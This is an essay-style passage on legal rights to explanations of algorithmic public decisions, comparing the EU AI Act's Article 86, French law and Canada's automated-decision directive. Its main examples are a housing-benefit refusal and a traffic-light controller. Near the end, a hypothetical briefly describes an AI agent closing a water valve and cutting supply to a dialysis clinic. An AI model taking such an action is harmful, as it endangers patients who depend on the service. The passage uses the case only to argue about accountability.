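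The technical documentation covers earlier decisions, made during design. Providers must record what the system is designed to optimise, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and they must keep the file for ten years. If the flooded underpass's pump controller counted as high-risk, an inspector could learn from this file that the vendor had minimised average error over a year. The file is for regulators, though, and residents have no general right to read it.

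Human oversight concerns the level of authority. Deployers must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the provider must design the system so that overseers can interpret its output, override that output or stop the system. A guardian of an AI agent in Shenzhen would need something similar. These requirements do not guarantee that an overseer has time to look at each case.

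Before a public body starts using most kinds of high-risk system, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. It must describe who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the body reuse parts of the data protection assessment it must already make. This saves work, but a city could be tempted to copy across an assessment that did not cover whether the decisions were fair.

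The same amendments could help with systems that several companies build together. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give, and a company that breaks this duty now risks a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. In the invented street-crossing accident, investigators could follow the chain only because the carmaker's contracts already contained such terms.

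The Act requires police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to document each use in the case file. To search for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours of starting, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). They must also report their use of these systems every year.

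### Article 86 and its exception for infrastructure

Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers its effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights harmful.

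Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it also covers decisions that an official makes based on a model's output. A clerk's signature on the housing benefit refusal would therefore not rule out a claim under Article 86. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the woman could rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated and on Article 86 if it was not.

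Article 86, as amended, still makes a large exception, covering systems in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Point 2 concerns safety components in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity (SpringLex, 2024). The Act also exempts these systems from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and their providers register them with national authorities instead of in the main EU database.

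A learned traffic light controller probably falls under point 2. AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a high-risk system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. Software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change is not high-risk. This suggests that a controller that acts by itself would have to keep logs, while the logging duties would not apply to a tool like Google's Green Light, whose proposals an engineer has to implement.

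The Service Desk based its examples on draft guidelines, and the July amendments have since made the boundary less certain. Software used only to improve performance or efficiency in ways unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger people is. A controller that aims to shorten queues could arguably be either. Many junctions have a separate device that prevents conflicting green lights, so an operator might argue that a bad decision by the controller causes only delay. But the Service Desk points out that failed traffic control can hold up ambulances. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald describes the draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status for infrastructure, since a system has to meet several conditions at once.

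If the controller counts as high-risk, the city will have to keep logs and the provider will have to record what the controller optimises. But a pedestrian who waits 40 seconds longer will have no right to an explanation based on these records.

The dates are complicated, because the July amendments postponed some parts of the Act and not others.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's general provisions, apparently including Article 86 |
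| 2 December 2027 | Logging, documentation, oversight and assessment duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use on the new start date stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a benefit model in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to produce the logs the Act requires.

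Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, and *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date, so on its face the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. A city could argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until then, though someone could reply that the Annex III list is clear enough to identify them. The European Commission was still preparing guidance on Article 86 when it published its draft in May 2026. It is too early to measure compliance with any of these duties.

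### What a French administration must disclose

France wrote a right of this kind into its administrative code in 2016, and it covers cities as well as the national government. An administration that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must state this in the decision. If the person asks, it must tell her, in a form she can understand:

1. how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
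2. which data it processed and where they came from;
3. the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to her situation;
4. the operations the algorithm carried out.

For the refused benefit, the second item on the French list would reveal the payslip and its source, and the third would show that the model had treated one month as typical. The list is closer to what the Vienna expert wanted than to what the CJEU requires. It gives a person more to check but does not entitle her to a counterfactual, so she may have to work out that €1,500 was the cutoff. The list also does not cover the reasons for the design, such as why the vendor chose to forecast a year's income from one payslip.

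Unlike the GDPR right, the French right also covers decisions that are only partly automated. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void under French law if it lacks the notice that an algorithm was involved.

In a decision of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, also required the administration to control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated the person concerned. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision about an individual. Nor can an algorithm whose workings the administration cannot disclose without breaching a legal secret. Under the EU judgment, by contrast, a court weighs a company's secret against the individual's interest.

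The rule on self-revision is narrower than the ban on machine learning that many people describe. A city could train a model, test it, have an official approve it and leave it unchanged until the next approval. New York's fire-risk model, which the Fire Department trains every month, could meet the condition if someone checked each version before use. A more serious difficulty is that a fixed model can still be unreadable. A fixed deep neural network would satisfy the rule but might fail the duty to explain in detail. Amsterdam's Smart Check, with its 15 curves, would have had a much better chance of meeting both requirements.

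Compliance has been uneven. The Défenseur des droits, France's human rights ombudsman, reported in November 2024 that human involvement in some algorithmic decisions was superficial or absent, and called for stronger rights to information and explanation. France's national family benefits fund scores households to decide whom to inspect. In 2023 it gave the campaign group La Quadrature du Net the source code of two old models but withheld the current one, arguing that people might use it to avoid detection. Under both French law and the EU rules, choosing someone for an inspection may not count as a "decision" about that person. If so, the right to an explanation would apply only when the fund reduced the person's benefit, after the score had already led to an inspection.

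### Canada's scale of explanations

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, varies the duty according to how much is at stake. Before using a system, a federal department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places it on one of four levels. The original directive set these duties:

| Level | Likely impact | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
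| I | Little or none, easily reversed | A general account of common results, for example on a website |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | On request, when the decision denies someone a benefit or service |
| III | High, hard to reverse | With every such denial |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | With every such denial |

A later revision specified that an explanation should include the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and the main factors behind the decision.

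The questionnaire scores a system's impact as a percentage of the highest possible score. Level II ends at 50 percent and level III at 75. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for precautions, such as consultation and data quality checks, the method takes 15 percent off its impact score. If the housing benefit model scored 55 percent, it would be on level III, and under the original rules the woman would receive an explanation with the refusal. Good precautions would move the model to level II, and she would have to ask for it. The precautions may well make a mistake less likely, but they don't help her notice one. It would be better to base the duty to explain on the impact score before the deduction.

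Unlike a single rule, scaling spares a department from writing thousands of letters about trivial decisions and lets it spend the effort on the refusals that harm people most. The weakness is that the department scores itself. Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can challenge the answers, but only if the assessment exists. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues released a register of about 300 uses of AI by federal bodies. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. Some of those 300 tools made no decisions about anyone or predated the rule, so the gap overstates the number of breaches, but it is still too wide for outsiders to assume that departments were complying.

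The directive binds federal departments, not cities. A resident of Toronto or Montreal who wants an explanation from the city must rely on provincial law. Quebec, for example, requires public bodies to tell people when a decision is based exclusively on automated processing of their personal information and, on request, to give the reasons and main factors behind it.

### Checking an explanation against the statute

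A refusal letter can clearly state a reason that does not legally justify the refusal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose a way for software to detect such reasons. They tried it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, under which counties must send people a written notice of the legal basis for refusing, reducing or ending their benefits.

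OpenAI's language model o1 translated the programme's regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source, and then translated the reason in a notice into the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true at once, checked the rules together with the notice's reason, the facts of the case and the outcome. If they cannot all be true, the notice does not justify the decision, and the solver returns a small group of conflicting rules, which a reviewer can trace to sections of the regulations.

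In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The regulation becomes

income > limit → not eligible.

With a limit of $2,082, everything in the notice was consistent. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" without changing the reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the section on income limits.

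The appeal record for this case includes two limits, $2,082 and $1,354, for different routes into the programme. The man's income was over both. Someone with an income of $1,700 would be over only the lower one, and she could not tell from the words "gross income limit" which one the county had applied. The software would check her notice correctly only if someone had given it the right limit.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the method on 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case twice, once with the real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver distinguished the real outcomes from the reversed ones with 97.7 percent accuracy overall and 90 percent on student status, the lowest of the five categories. It was less reliable at finding the right section of the regulations, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for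 income to 0.83 for citizenship. An F1 score of 1 means that a program names every relevant provision and no others.

Reversing the outcome produces a very obvious error that a county is unlikely to make, such as writing that it approved someone's benefits because she earns too much. Counties are more likely to overlook an exemption, cite last year's limit or use a wrong figure, and the test did not include deliberate errors of these kinds. The researchers acknowledge that they chose cases that depended on a single rule, while real decisions often involve several rules and some discretion.

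In the housing benefit case, the refusal letter gives the woman's income as €24,000, above the limit of €18,000. That is a legally valid reason, so the solver would accept it even if the income figure were wrong, unless someone had also entered her actual income. It would also accept a lawful reason that was not the real one, for instance if a risk score had led an official to search her file for grounds to refuse. A careful city would check the explanation against the law, as the proposal does, and also against the system, as a regulator does by rerunning the model.

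The method has a major practical advantage because it needs no access to the model. A legal aid office could use it on letters its clients bring in, whether the decision came from a neural network, a written rule or an official. Agencies could also use it before sending a letter, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

### Testing the rules on the two decisions

If the AI Act's duties were fully in force and the traffic light controller counted as high-risk, EU law would give the woman very different access to the causes of the two decisions.

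| Level | Refused housing benefit | New signal timing |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | She can obtain the payslip data the model used | Detector readings stay with the city unless a law on public documents opens them |
| Model | She can ask what role the model played and perhaps what would have changed the result | The city must keep logs, but owes her no explanation |
| Design | The reasons for the design go to regulators | The same |
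| Authority | The city has to answer her | The city must appoint a competent overseer, but need not tell her who it is |

The right to an explanation can help correct individual decisions, but only for people who ask. If a woman is refused a benefit because a model relied on one payslip that included back pay, she can probably learn enough to correct the mistake. She would still not learn why the model relied on that payslip, so the next person with back pay may receive the same refusal.

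Removing the exception in Article 86 would not be enough to get her an explanation of the traffic lights. The article covers a person "subject to a decision" that significantly affects her, and an extra 40 seconds at a crossing would hardly qualify. The GDPR does not help either, because the signal controller did not use her personal data. The French rules cover individual decisions, as does the Canadian directive, apart from the general account it requires at level I. Each of these obstacles is enough by itself to deny her an explanation, like the redundant sensors in the flood example, so a lawmaker would have to remove several at once.

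A resident who has not received any decision could still request the controller's source code, because French law treats source code held by an administration as a public document, with exceptions for security and business secrets. But complicated code is not an explanation, as the CJEU observed about complicated formulas.

### Should the right cover decisions addressed to no one?

One argument for extending the right to an explanation is that small losses to many people can add up to more than the loss from many decisions that already carry the right. Suppose a traffic signal controller makes 20,000 pedestrians a day wait 40 seconds longer each and saves 30,000 drivers 30 seconds each. The pedestrians lose about 222 hours a day and the drivers gain 250, so the controller has reduced total waiting, as it was built to do. No pedestrian loses enough to complain, and the city has no refusal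 letter to defend.

Such a decision also has an explanation people could understand. The new timing reduces total waiting only if a minute of a pedestrian's time counts for less than 250 ÷ 222, or about 1.13, minutes of a driver's. If the city had valued pedestrians' time 20 percent more highly than drivers', it would have kept the old timing. This counterfactual is like the one the CJEU suggested, except that it changes the design instead of someone's personal data. Residents can learn from it what they could ask the council to change.

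One objection to extending the right to an explanation to decisions such as traffic-light timing is that the right exists so that people can contest decisions about themselves. The CJEU gives this as the right's main purpose in the GDPR. Someone refused a benefit can use an explanation to correct a factual error, but a pedestrian who objects to the timing of the lights disagrees with the city about whose time matters. Such disagreements are usually settled in elections or council meetings. An individual right could also favour residents with the time and money to pursue it, who might get the lights on their own street changed at others' expense.

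The number of requests is another problem. If every resident could demand an explanation for every red light, the city would have to answer automatically, and the answers would be of little use.

Revealing how infrastructure works also carries a risk, because someone who knew exactly which readings make a grid operator's software disconnect a neighbourhood might try to fake them. The Act treats these systems as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The same concern may explain the exception in Article 86, although it justifies withholding thresholds much better than it justifies withholding every reason for a decision.

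These objections count against giving each resident a personal right to an explanation, but the city may still have a duty to explain. It could publish an explanation whenever it changes a controller's objective or installs a new version, giving the goal, the official who approved it, each group's average wait before and after, and the nearest alternative it rejected. It would then answer questions from the council or a residents' association, either of which could act as a forum in Bovens's sense. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the design of an explanation should start from who needs it. It distinguishes the people a decision affects, who need something they can act on, from validators such as auditors and advocacy groups, who assess whether a system is fair. For a signal plan, a validator is the more useful recipient.

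Canada's rule for low-impact systems, which requires a general account of common results, comes closest to this, and Canada's questionnaire already covers effects on communities as well as individuals. A city could adopt both ideas and require a fuller public account as the combined effect grows. This would take modest work, since the city would publish a few times a year and the AI Act will require much of the underlying documentation.

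The exception for infrastructure is hardest to defend when a system's decision singles somebody out. In the burst water main example, an AI agent ordered the closure of a valve and a dialysis clinic lost its water. A patient who missed treatment would have suffered far more than the woman who was refused housing benefit, and would have an obvious reason to ask why. If the agent counted as a safety component of the water supply, the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Lawmakers could keep protecting sensitive technical details and still give the patient an explanation by letting a court or regulator decide what to withhold, as the CJEU requires for trade secrets.
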